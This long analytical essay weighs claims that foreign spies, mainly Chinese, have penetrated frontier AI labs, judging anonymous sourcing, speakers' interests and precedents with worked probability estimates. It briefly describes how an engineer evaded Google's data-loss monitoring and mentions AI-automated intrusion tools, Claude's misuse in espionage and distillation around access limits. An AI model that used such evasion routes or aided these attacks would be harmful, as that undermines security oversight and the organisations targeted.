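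These cases show that the Chinese state will threaten relatives. But the man in New Jersey was a fugitive it wanted back, and the students had to report their whereabouts. Neither case shows how often the state threatens an engineer's parents to get training code, and no public case involves a frontier lab.

Known recruiters have often relied on money and flattery. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The hosts paid for his trip and gave him a fee, and Xu later asked him for technical information. By then the FBI was working with GE, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. Chinese intelligence also paid two former American intelligence officers, Kevin Mallory of the CIA and Ron Hansen of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

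Nationality is very weak evidence of which employee might be a spy. Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers, 760 of them from China (in line with MacroPolo's 38%), and two of those 760 are informants for China. A researcher picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an informant. Learning that the researcher is from China raises this to 1 in 380. The likelihood ratio is about 2.6, and it can't go much higher while so many innocent colleagues are also from China. A lab that suspected everyone from China would be wrong about 758 of the 760. If one of the two informants were American, the ratio would fall to about 1.3, and the lab would also miss that informant.

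The number of people a state could pressure is relevant to a separate question, whether the lab has any informant at all. If each of the 760 independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an informant, the chance that at least one was would be about 53%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 7%. Horowitz's firm had a rough idea of the headcount, but the answer depends mostly on the chance per person, which nobody outside an intelligence service can estimate well.

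In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the US Justice Department's China Initiative to fight Chinese economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), MIT Technology Review journalists Guo, Aloe and Hao identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or positions.

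Some of those prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to agree. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by the time the journalists published. Many of the others were in China and never faced trial, so the figure doesn't show that the rest were innocent. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice. But he thought grouping the cases under that name had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

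Even the initiative's investigators, who had subpoenas, struggled to turn a connection to China into evidence of spying, and a commentator who has only the connection has much weaker evidence. This doesn't show that spies are rare at AI labs, because the initiative dealt largely with universities, where much of the research is open, and because good spies tend not to get caught.

### Comey in 2014 and Thiel in 2019

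General claims like this predate the frontier labs. In October 2014 James Comey, then FBI director, told CBS's 60 Minutes that there were two kinds of big companies in the United States: those the Chinese had hacked, and those that didn't know the Chinese had hacked them. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security researcher at McAfee, had divided the world's largest companies in nearly the same way in 2011, without naming China, so Comey was adapting a saying from the security industry.

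No company could provide evidence against Comey's claim if it is taken literally, because a firm that searched its network and found nothing would count as one that didn't know it had been hacked. But Comey had much better grounds than Andreessen did ten years later. His agents had investigated such intrusions, and five months earlier the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking five named companies and a trade union. The indictment gave dates and described what the officers had taken, and the victims could confirm or deny these details.

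Comey's remark is therefore decent evidence that Chinese hackers had got into a great many American companies by 2014. It supports a fairly high prior for some kind of intrusion at any large technology company, but it is much weaker support for claims that a state has taken a lab's most valuable secrets. Comey also compared the Chinese hackers to a drunk burglar who kicks in the door and knocks over a vase on the way out. If they were still that clumsy, the labs would have found plenty of signs of intrusion by now, but Chinese hackers have become much quieter since then.

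The investor Peter Thiel came closer to today's claims. In July 2019 he told a conservative conference in Washington that the FBI and the CIA should ask Google three questions. The first was how many foreign intelligence services had infiltrated its AI work, which he called its Manhattan Project. The second was whether its senior managers believed that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated the company. The third was whether that belief was why Google would work with the Chinese military but not the American one, on the theory that China would steal the technology anyway.

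Phrasing an accusation as a question lets a speaker spread it without claiming to know anything. Thiel supported his only with Google's conduct, which had a simpler explanation. Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. It denied working with the Chinese military.

President Trump tweeted that his administration would take a look. About a week later, his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that he and the president had looked and knew of no work by Google with the Chinese government that raised concerns. Two days later, Trump wrote that there might or might not be a national security problem, and that they would find out if there was.

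Mnuchin's answer was only about Google's cooperation with Beijing. A company can have spies without cooperating with anyone, so his answer is weak evidence against Thiel's suggestion. The administration published no findings about infiltration, and Thiel identified no instance of it. Ding's thefts from Google began almost three years later, and the courts have found only that one engineer committed them, so they can't show that Thiel was right about the company in 2019.

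## Unnamed officials and "people familiar" in the press

Comey and Thiel at least spoke under their own names. Much of the news about spying on AI companies comes from people identified only as "a US official" or "people familiar with the matter". They may know far more than an investor does. An editor also has to approve a newspaper's sources, whereas the Harris brothers decided for themselves which of their interviewees to believe.

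### What the editor knows

The Associated Press (AP)'s published rules let reporters use anonymous sources only for information, not for opinion or speculation. The information must be vital to the story and available only on condition of anonymity, and the source must be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A manager must know who the source is and approve the use. AP normally wants more than one such source, and the story must explain why the sources asked for anonymity.

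The New York Times also requires at least one editor to know who the source is. It tightened its rules in March 2016, after two mistaken front-page stories that relied on unnamed officials. One said that Tashfeen Malik, who carried out the San Bernardino shooting with her husband, had talked openly on social media about supporting jihad before the United States gave her a visa. In fact she had done so in private messages. From then on, one of the paper's most senior editors had to approve any story whose central claim came entirely from unnamed sources.

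The officials in the Malik story were real and held the jobs they claimed, but they were wrong. An editor can confirm that a source exists and could plausibly know something, but can seldom see the classified file the source describes. So the rules on unnamed sources screen out impostors better than they catch honest mistakes.

AP's rules should also keep out guesses. Andreessen's assumption and Coxon's 90% are opinions, so a reporter could quote them only with a name attached. If an unnamed official told AP that a lab had a Chinese informant, an editor should have asked how the official knew. A forecaster could reasonably give that report more weight than either man's remark, although not every outlet has AP's rules and editors sometimes bend them.

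"People familiar with the matter" is the vaguest of the usual descriptions. The phrase could mean employees, contractors, lawyers, officials, or people at a rival company, and it can be unclear what they are familiar with. In November 2026 the Financial Times described how the labs were protecting themselves from spies, and Constantin writes that it cited "a person familiar with each company's plans". That could be one person who knew about both OpenAI and Anthropic, or one at each. A source could be right that OpenAI had put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, since people who work there walk past them, without knowing anything about informants.

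The best evidence in Constantin's article comes from a named company, Anthropic. Before it listed its shares that month, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it. A company can be sued over false statements in such a filing, so the attempts almost certainly happened. But Anthropic doesn't blame a state in the quoted passage, and many of the fake applicants at other American technology companies have been North Koreans who wanted the salary. Anthropic also warns in the filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join, but it describes this as a risk, not as something that has happened.

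### Where the Financial Times report came from

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI could not protect their models from skilled government hackers. Gupta, retelling the story, attributes the finding to "security reviews" and leaves out that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. That detail is in the Reuters version, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The two people put both companies at or just below SL3 on the RAND scale. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report. News agencies often use that phrase when their own reporters haven't confirmed a story, and it doesn't mean they found anything wrong with it.

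In a later Reuters story, published by Khaleej Times as *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments behind the rating and had not had access to Anthropic's systems. RAND and OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters.

If Anthropic is right, researchers at RAND judged the companies' security from outside, two people learned the result, and the Financial Times reported it. The newspaper would then have two sources for what RAND concluded, but only one, RAND itself, for how secure the labs are.

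RAND's rating could be too low or too high because the reviewers lacked access. Anthropic says it limits what it publishes about its controls to avoid helping attackers, so the reviewers may not have known about some of them. They may also have missed weaknesses that only an inside test would reveal. In the reports of its reply, Anthropic doesn't claim a higher level, which fits the admission in its August risk report.

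Brianna Rosen gave the Financial Times much the same assessment under her own name. She worked at the White House National Security Council, has studied the two companies' security practices, and now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. She said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is slightly harsher than what the two unnamed people said. Her statement is probably worth more than either of theirs because her reputation would suffer if she were wrong. It would add much more if she had reached her conclusion independently, but it is unclear from the retellings whether she had seen RAND's assessments.

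Neither Rosen nor the two unnamed people said that anyone had broken in. An SL3 rating describes how vulnerable a lab is, and the retellings mention no intruder, stolen file or date of a break-in. A forecaster who had already read Anthropic's admission should hardly change their estimate of the chance that spies have penetrated a lab.

The National Security Agency came closer to the subject of theft that week, when it warned that unpublished discoveries at AI labs might break widely used encryption. An adversary who stole those discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory read a great deal of sensitive Western data, it said. The agency described theft only as a possibility, but it might well have used the same words if it knew of a real theft and wanted to keep that secret, so the warning is little evidence either way.

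The claim got stronger as other outlets retold it. The Taiwanese site UDN (聯合新聞網) opens its version, *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, by saying that hackers linked to China and other governments are very likely to break in. The rating can't support that forecast. Khaleej Times and others put the story below a more dramatic one about Chinese hackers in the networks of the CIA and the FBI, so a hurried reader could easily think the hackers had got into Anthropic and OpenAI too.

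### The New York Times report of the same day

The New York Times published that more dramatic story, also on 4 December. It did report intrusions, though not at any AI company. US officials told the newspaper that they suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into systems at several government agencies. The hackers had used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can move quickly from one organisation to the next. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, a Chinese engineer released the tool in summer 2026 to help organisations improve their defences, and attackers then adapted it.

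Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* compares what the officials said with an alert about Artex that the FBI had published on 13 November. The alert warned that intruders were using Artex to automate attacks from initial reconnaissance to copying data, and that some had gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. But the alert didn't mention the agency breaches or blame China for them.

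Microsoft separately reported that a China-aligned group had used Artex against hundreds of organisations. Gulf News points out that this doesn't show the same group broke into the agencies. So in the published record, the link between China and these breaches depends on unnamed officials.

Finding Artex on a government network is weak evidence of who put it there, because anyone can download it and many people evidently have. The nationality of the engineer who wrote it is even weaker evidence. The officials may have had better evidence, for instance that the hackers used servers investigators had already traced to a Chinese group. Investigators often keep such details secret, so their absence from the newspaper is only weak evidence that the officials had none. China's embassy denied the accusation. President Trump told Fox News "We spy on China, they spy on us", which neither confirms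 nor denies it.

The CIA part of the story also sounds worse than it was. A US official told the Associated Press that the breached system held no classified information. The agency used it to analyse open-source intelligence, which is material anybody can obtain. Gulf News connects Artex to all three agencies in its opening, but later says that the New York Times linked the tool to the FBI's National Crime Information Center and to Agriculture Department systems, and describes the CIA breach separately. Investigators had not yet established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive.

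For the labs, the story mildly supports a claim few people doubted, that hackers tied to China target important American networks and get into some of them. It is more interesting as an example of what unnamed officials will tell a reporter. They named the victims, the tool and the suspected country while investigators were still assessing the damage. A forecaster can ask whether any official has given similar details about a breach at a frontier lab.

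### How earlier stories turned out

The nearest precedent is Metz's July 2024 New York Times story about the 2023 hack of OpenAI's internal messaging systems. His sources were two people familiar with the incident, who said that executives had not disclosed the hack publicly, because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. They also said that the company had not told the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, because it saw no threat to national security.

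OpenAI's statement confirmed an incident, but not what the hacker took or who he was. Nobody seems to have contradicted the main account since, so the two unnamed people were very probably right that somebody broke in.

Their account is much weaker evidence of who did it. Executives thought the hacker was a private individual, but they hadn't asked the FBI, which is better equipped than a start-up to find a tie to a foreign government. The newspaper's headline said the theft had raised fears that China could steal OpenAI's secrets too. Somebody who saw only the headline might have mistaken this fear about the future for news of something China had already done.

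In a notorious story of this kind, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that a Chinese military unit had got tiny spy chips added to server circuit boards while they were being made for Supermicro, an American company. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people, including six current or former national security officials.

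Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it in detail. Apple added that it was not under a gag order. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, which tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware.

Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security expert and one of the few people Bloomberg named, was also troubled by the article. He said he had explained to a reporter how such a chip might work in theory, and that the attack in the article closely resembled his explanation. Sources who agree with a theory a reporter describes to them provide weaker evidence than sources who describe the same thing unprompted.

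Bloomberg did not retract the story. In February 2021 it published a longer one that drew on more than 50 people and alleged that China had exploited Supermicro's products for years. A few gave their names, and some of those described briefings in which American officials had warned about added chips. But the new cases mostly concerned the Pentagon, Intel and others, not Apple or Amazon. Supermicro denied this story too, and nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards.

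It is unlikely that 17 people made the whole story up, but several may have sat through the same briefing or read the same classified report, and a mistake in it would have misled all of them. A forecaster should probably think it unlikely that Apple and Amazon found spy chips in their servers. The broader claim that China tampered with some of Supermicro's products is still open.

Other stories were settled much faster. On 30 December 2016 the Washington Post, citing unnamed US officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The utility had found something suspicious on one laptop, which was not connected to the grid. The Post corrected the story within about a day, and by 2 January it reported that Russia did not seem to have targeted the utility.

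In December 2020 Reuters, again citing unnamed people, reported that hackers working for a foreign government had been reading internal email at the US Treasury and an agency of the Commerce Department. Three of its sources said investigators suspected Russia. The Commerce Department confirmed a breach the same day, and in April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

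| Story | Unnamed sources | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont utility, 2016 | US officials | The Post withdrew its main claim within about a day |
| Supermicro, 2018 | 17 people | The companies denied it; nobody has produced an altered board |
| US Treasury and Commerce, 2020 | People familiar with the matter | The government confirmed it and later blamed Russia |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Two people | OpenAI confirmed an incident but not the details |

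Leaving out Supermicro, the sources were right in two cases out of three, but three cases are too few to estimate their accuracy precisely. A forecaster who began by treating every possible accuracy rate as equally likely would now be 95% sure that the true rate lies between 19% and 93%.

Even that range is too narrow, because the cases were not drawn at random but included because they are well known. People tend to remember stories that were dramatically confirmed or embarrassingly wrong. Newspapers have printed many stories about hacking that relied on unnamed sources, and most were never settled in public. Those that are settled tend to involve a victim willing to speak, like the Commerce Department. Claims about spies inside companies may be among the hardest to settle, so the known cases are a particularly poor guide to them.

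A single rate would also combine different claims within a story. The 2024 story can be right about the intrusion and wrong about the hacker. All four stories are about computers or hardware, so they aren't evidence of how accurate unnamed sources are when they accuse an employee of working for a foreign service.

### Has an official said it directly?

No unnamed official appears to have told a news organisation directly that a foreign state has penetrated a frontier lab. The officials who came closest spoke to the Harris brothers, and journalists then reported what the brothers wrote.

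In July 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They were addressing Congress rather than speaking anonymously to a reporter, and the headline describes labs as targets, which is a weaker claim than saying spies have penetrated them.

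A few years earlier the security agencies may not have been looking very hard for theft from AI labs. Mint's *China Is Stealing AI Secrets to Turbocharge Spying, U.S. Says*, from 2023, reports that the FBI had concentrated on makers of AI chips more than on AI companies. Several unnamed former officials explained that stolen algorithms, even those behind an advanced system, could be obsolete within six months. The cases in the article are an Apple employee accused of taking secrets from its self-driving car programme and a dispute between two companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment, although the headline suggests thefts from AI labs. If officials thought an AI lab's algorithms were hardly worth stealing, their silence about the labs in those years is weak evidence that nobody was stealing them.

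The closest thing to a direct statement is about Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, and it has nothing to do with China. In October 2026 an unnamed law-enforcement official described the FBI's investigation to the Wall Street Journal, and Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect* gives a detailed account. The official said Alfozan might have stolen information to offer it to the Saudi government, even if nobody had recruited him. A charge of economic espionage could be based on a plan to approach the Saudis later. The official also said the investigation might lead to no further charges. Alfozan's lawyer said he had heard nothing from the government about new charges and that his client would fight the case.

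If the official is right, Alfozan may have been a thief looking for a buyer. He would be a state's informant only if he had passed something on, and the official did not say that he had. CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that investigators could not read the encrypted data stored on the device. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

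Readers can check much of the background to the official's remarks because the FBI filed a complaint in court. In it, the FBI says cameras recorded Alfozan nearly a dozen times in September near the conference room, which he had no authority to use, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The room itself had no camera when somebody planted the device. At the bail hearing, the judge questioned a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the entire bond, The Jerusalem Post reports. The letter is some evidence that the Saudi government wanted him out of jail, but a consulate might also help a citizen who had never spied for it.

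The unnamed official was also more careful than a named one, Attorney General Todd Blanche. On the day the arrest became public, Blanche called the theft of such technology "a serious threat to our national security". The unnamed official explained that the Saudi state might not have been involved.

The lack of any such statement about Chinese spies may be only slightly reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some frontier lab has a Chinese informant or intruder. If one does, there is a 10% chance that an official would have told a major newspaper by now and that the paper would have printed it. If none does, there is still a 3% chance of a mistaken story like the one about the Vermont utility. Such a story would raise the forecaster's estimate to about 83%, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 58%.

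The 10% is lower than officials' openness about hacked government agencies might suggest, because officials knew about those breaches and the government may not know about one at a lab. Even after OpenAI told its whole staff about the 2023 hack, the news took 15 months to reach a newspaper.

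## What the speakers stand to gain

A speaker's motive weakens a claim as evidence to the extent that the speaker would have made the claim even if it were untrue, but a motive doesn't make the claim false. Someone who sells burglar alarms, for example, has a reason to say there are burglars in the neighbourhood, but may well be right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commentator has a 50% chance of saying a lab has a spy if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a forecaster who started at 60% should move to about 88%. The forecaster then learns that the commentator's firm makes money when companies fear spies, and raises the 10% to 40%. The ratio falls to 1.25 and the forecast to about 65%. The forecast stays above 60% because the commentator's motive isn't evidence that the lab has no spy.

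In practice, a motive usually makes people more likely to speak when the claim is true, too. If the commentator's chance of speaking about a real spy rises to 80%, the ratio is 2. Because he is so keen to talk about spies, his silence would also be stronger evidence against one, and should lower the forecast from 60% to about 33%.

A motive also weakens a claim less when the speaker probably knows the facts. Suppose a man tells the truth if he knows it and otherwise always claims that there is a spy, because it suits him. If there is a 50% chance that he knows, the likelihood ratio of his claim is still 2. If the chance is 5%, the ratio is 1.05. A claim from a well-informed official with a budget to defend can therefore be better evidence than one from an impartial outsider.

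### Investors, advisers and security firms

Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested on both sides of the argument over open models. In December 2023 it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. Governments could hurt such a company by restricting open models, and a common reason for restricting them is that China could use them. If China already copies everything, that reason no longer applies. But the firm has also bought shares in OpenAI, and those shares would lose value if customers believed what Andreessen said about the company.

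Andreessen has also made the case for openness to policymakers. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*, quotes him telling an audience in Washington that software companies are "very easily penetrated", and that a thief could pay a cleaner to put a USB stick into a machine at three in the morning. Andreessen concluded that developers should publish their code so that more people can find its flaws. This is a respectable argument about software flaws, but it doesn't help a lab that wants to keep its model from China, since publishing the model would give China a copy.

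The others in his 2024 quarrel also had interests. Khosla was an OpenAI investor, and Musk was suing the company at the time, as Hetzner notes.

Wang's interests changed around the time he spoke. Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, and in January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper ad to tell President Trump that America must win the AI war. In June 2025, the month of his claim about spies, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired him to lead its AI work. Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and was then the best-known American company publishing its models openly.

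Zero Hedge's *Ex-Trump NSC Official Fears OpenAI 'Completely Penetrated' By Multiple Spy Agencies* reports Steinman's claim that OpenAI is "completely penetrated by multiple intelligence agencies". Steinman is chief executive of Galvanick, and he gains from the claim mostly as any security company does when people worry about security. GeekWire describes Galvanick's customers as aerospace and telecoms manufacturers, and when the company raised $10 million, it presented its first product as a system for detecting attacks on industrial sites. He may also have a more direct interest in frightening AI companies, because Summation's podcast page *Galvanick CEO Josh Steinman* describes Galvanick as building tools to secure AI systems as well as industrial infrastructure. But when asked for a remedy, he recommended careful hiring, which Galvanick doesn't sell.

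Gladstone AI has a clearer interest. In a 2024 press release, it described itself as a for-profit company that earns most of its revenue from government and avoids money from venture capitalists and donors. It sells training, AI products and consulting. Avoiding investors frees it from one kind of pressure but makes it more dependent on officials who think AI is a national security problem. Its 2025 report offers in-person briefings straight after a redacted passage on staff vetting. Briefings are a sensible way to share sensitive material, but they can also help the firm meet potential clients.

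In the same press release, Edouard Harris said that he and his brother had founded AI start-ups and were sceptical of regulation when they began their investigation, but that lab insiders changed their minds. If so, the interviews shaped their opinion more than their business did. But we have only his word for it, and a firm that had wanted government work from the start would probably say something similar.

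### Documented interests and guesses about intent

Gladstone's first report also shows how a documented interest can lead people to guess at intent. The State Department commissioned it for $250,000, according to VentureBeat. One of its three authors, Mark Beall, had recently left Gladstone to run Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political fundraising group) that launched the day the report came out. Jeremie Harris told the reporter that Gladstone had nothing to do with the timing and wasn't affiliated with any organisation that had a vested interest in the outcome.

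The Daily Beast wrote that the report "appears to have doubled as a promotional effort" for the group. The payment, Beall's new job and the shared date are facts, but the promotional purpose is an inference from them. The inference may be right about Beall but wrong about the Harris brothers. It also has little bearing on the claim that every lab is penetrated, which appeared a year later in a report that Beall did not write.

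When Peter Thiel accused Google in 2019, he sat on Facebook's board and had co-founded Palantir, which sells software to the American military. His venture firm, Founders Fund, later invested in Galvanick. That investment doesn't show that Thiel influenced what Steinman said about OpenAI on a podcast six years after the Google accusation. A forecaster can allow for each man's interests without assuming that they coordinated their claims.

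### Former staff and officials

Aschenbrenner wrote his memo about weak security while he still worked at OpenAI, so any resentment over his later dismissal can't explain it. His later remarks about how the company treated him deserve more skepticism, because by then he had a reason to resent it. After leaving, he also started an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial interest in people taking his forecasts seriously.

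Coxon wants the labs to slow down. Infobae reports that he called for an international agreement on how much of the labs' resources should go into making AI smarter and how much into safety research. The usual objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. His claim about spies is an answer to that objection, because a lead is worth less if China can steal it. Even if he believes the claim, he had a strong reason to sound more certain than he was.

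He hadn't always stressed the Chinese threat, however. A month earlier, he had told the news site Axios that the labs sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia of China", which helped them justify pushing ahead. That fear weakened his case in September, but fear of Chinese theft supported it in October. The two views are consistent, because a lab may exaggerate how close its rivals are and still have a spy. But a forecaster should notice that each remark suited the argument he was making at the time.

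Officials may want larger budgets. In April 2023 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told a House subcommittee considering the bureau's budget that Chinese hackers would outnumber his cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if those staff worked on nothing but China. He had an obvious reason to say so, but also far better information than anyone on the subcommittee. War on the Rocks quotes his warnings that Chinese theft was "more brazen, more damaging than ever before" and that the FBI was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. That rate covers investigations across the whole economy and doesn't show how many found a spy or involved an AI lab.

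Claims of theft also help people who want tighter export controls on AI chips, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Amodei has argued for such controls and for government help against spies. A suspected theft is a convenient example for an official or executive who already supports the controls.

### One claim, opposite policies

The speakers draw strikingly different lessons from much the same claim.

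| Policy | Who supports it | How spies in the labs would help the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the models | Andreessen and Horowitz's firm | Secrecy fails anyway |
| Nationalise the research | A lab researcher who spoke to Jeremie Harris | Companies won't protect it themselves |
| Slow down | Coxon | China can steal any lead |
| Prepare a secure national project | Harris and Harris | China gets whatever the private labs build |
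| Vet staff more strictly | Steinman, Coxon, Harris and Harris | The spies may be employees |

The researcher took Harris aside during a tour of a lab and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier research, according to Harris and Harris. Coxon told Bet-David that he wasn't necessarily asking for nationalisation, but was surprised that the government hadn't done it. He also expected the government to ban Chinese nationals from the labs, which he found "a bit sad, because they are my friends". NDTV lists restrictive hiring rules among the things he advocates, but Infobae reports the ban as his prediction.

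The claim would also suit people who want to speed up AI development. The Trump administration rejects calls for a slowdown and cites competition with China, according to Antena 3. That argument doesn't depend on spying, but someone could add that if China steals each advance within months, America must keep making new ones. NDTV draws the opposite conclusion, that faster development without better protection only gives spies more to steal.

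Agreement among people who otherwise disagree would be especially good evidence if the claim hurt some of them. Suppose one speaker benefits from the claim and has a 40% chance of making it when it is false. Another would suffer from it and has only a 4% chance of doing so. Both have a 50% chance of making it when it is true. The likelihood ratios are 1.25 and 12.5, and together they would raise a forecaster's probability from 60% to about 96%.

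But Andreessen and Coxon can both find the claim useful even if they want opposite policies. If each has a 40% chance of making it when it is false, each ratio is 1.25, and together the two statements raise the forecaster's estimate only to about 70%. Even that assumes the speakers reached the claim independently, but most of them rely on the same argument, which infers penetration from weak defences.

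Supporters of a slowdown, of openness and of a national project can all use the claim that foreign spies have penetrated the labs to argue for their policies. The claim would be better evidence if it came from someone whose policy it would damage, such as a lab executive who wants to keep hiring freely from China or an official trying to persuade the public that the companies can regulate themselves.

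### Denials and silence

The same test applies to anyone who denies the claim. A lab that admitted to having a spy could lose customers who trust it with their documents and code. It could face lawsuits, and Chinese employees might leave if colleagues began to suspect them. Anthropic had another reason to be careful when Coxon spoke in October 2026, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Information's *Trump Admin Curbing Chinese Remote Chip Access* (2026) had discussed the planned sale in August.

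A denial from such a company would still be weak evidence against the claim, provided the company was less likely to issue one if it had a spy than if it didn't. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of flatly denying the claim if it has a spy and a 15% chance if it doesn't. A denial should lower a 60% forecast to 50%. Silence should raise it only to about 61%, because companies rarely comment on security whether or not they have a spy.

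The labs do speak about some threats from China. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to distil its models. A lab risks little by making that accusation, because it makes a Chinese rival's achievements look copied and supports tighter rules without suggesting that the lab hired a spy. A lab may therefore report distillation readily and still conceal an informant.

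Even an embarrassing disclosure can benefit the company that makes it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. The announcement was bad publicity because Anthropic had failed to prevent the misuse, but it also advertised what Claude could do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes two sceptics from the security industry. Dan Tentler wanted to see logs, and Bob Rudis called the report a "well-packaged demonstration" of familiar trends. Their doubts don't show that Anthropic was wrong to blame China.

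The US government has reasons both to publicize spying at AI labs and to keep quiet about it. Agencies may want money to catch spies, but a spy in a leading lab would be a failure by the agencies responsible for catching them. In September 2026 the White House backed a voluntary accord under which the companies would monitor themselves, and agreed with Beijing to hold talks on AI. Confirmed Chinese espionage at a lab would have complicated both. So officials could be silent for political reasons as easily as because there are no spies.

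Paul Triolo, who criticised Coxon, has spent much of his career advising companies on Chinese technology policy. Clients who do business in China might prefer calmer relations, and so might he. This possible interest hardly affects his objection that Coxon offered no evidence, because anyone can check that by listening to the interview.

Beijing denies almost every accusation of spying, so its denials are almost no evidence either way. An admission would be much more informative. Zero Hedge relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials indirectly acknowledged a role in Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American infrastructure, at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The newspaper's sources found the remarks somewhat ambiguous. American officials also took them as a warning over Taiwan, and if they were right, Beijing had a reason to make the admission. Beijing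 might also welcome a rumour that it had spies in every American lab, if the rumour drove Chinese researchers to return home.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

In law, a statement against interest is one that would harm the person making it. American courts can accept some hearsay of this kind when the speaker is unavailable as a witness, on the theory that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. The speaker's belief could still be false, however sincere.

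Anthropic's admission that it can't keep out the most capable state attackers is the labs' best example of a statement against the speaker's own interest, since rivals can quote it and it could worry customers. But the admission also supports Anthropic's request for government help, and the company will be in a better position if such an attack succeeds, because it warned people. Anthropic also had something to gain from describing the danger from foreign states in its share filing. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so its lawyers had reason to include anything plausible.

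Coxon made an unusually large sacrifice when he left Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he resigned after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested and become his to keep, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer to people who dismiss talk of dangerous AI as marketing, and it suggests that he probably meant what he said when he resigned.

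Giving up the equity is weaker evidence about the spies, because he did so by resigning over the danger of AI and would have lost it even if he had never mentioned China. He made the claim about spies a month later and lost little more by it, apart from facing criticism and perhaps losing some friends. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could lose money if the public believed him, but nobody would expect a podcast remark to change the company's value much.

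A sincere speaker may still not know whether a lab has a spy. Suppose a speaker has a 10% chance of knowing. If he knows and is honest, he reports the truth, and otherwise he has a 50% chance of claiming there is a spy. If a forecaster is 80% sure that the speaker is honest, his claim that there is a spy should raise a 60% forecast to about 64%. If the speaker makes a sacrifice that leaves the forecaster certain of his honesty, the claim should raise it to about 65%. If the forecaster is still only 80% sure but the speaker has a 50% chance of knowing, the claim should raise it to about 78%.

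Daniel Kokotajlo's sacrifice is more relevant, because he made it to keep his freedom to criticise. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them. But his claim that the CCP had probably penetrated the labs was one he had heard from security experts, who had given up nothing to make it.

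## Why the claims are hard to confirm or refute

The security experts Kokotajlo quoted might have struggled to prove their claim even if they had tried. A spy who copies a lab's methods leaves the original files in place, so nobody will know about the theft unless someone notices the copying or later recognises the copy. The people most likely to find out often can't talk about it.

### Who would know

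Google did not find Ding's main series of uploads until more than a year and a half after the first one. Prosecutors say he evaded Google's monitoring by pasting material from company files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023 Google caught him making a later upload, and he said he only wanted evidence of his work there. It found the main series at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google might have taken much longer to catch a thief who avoided public events.

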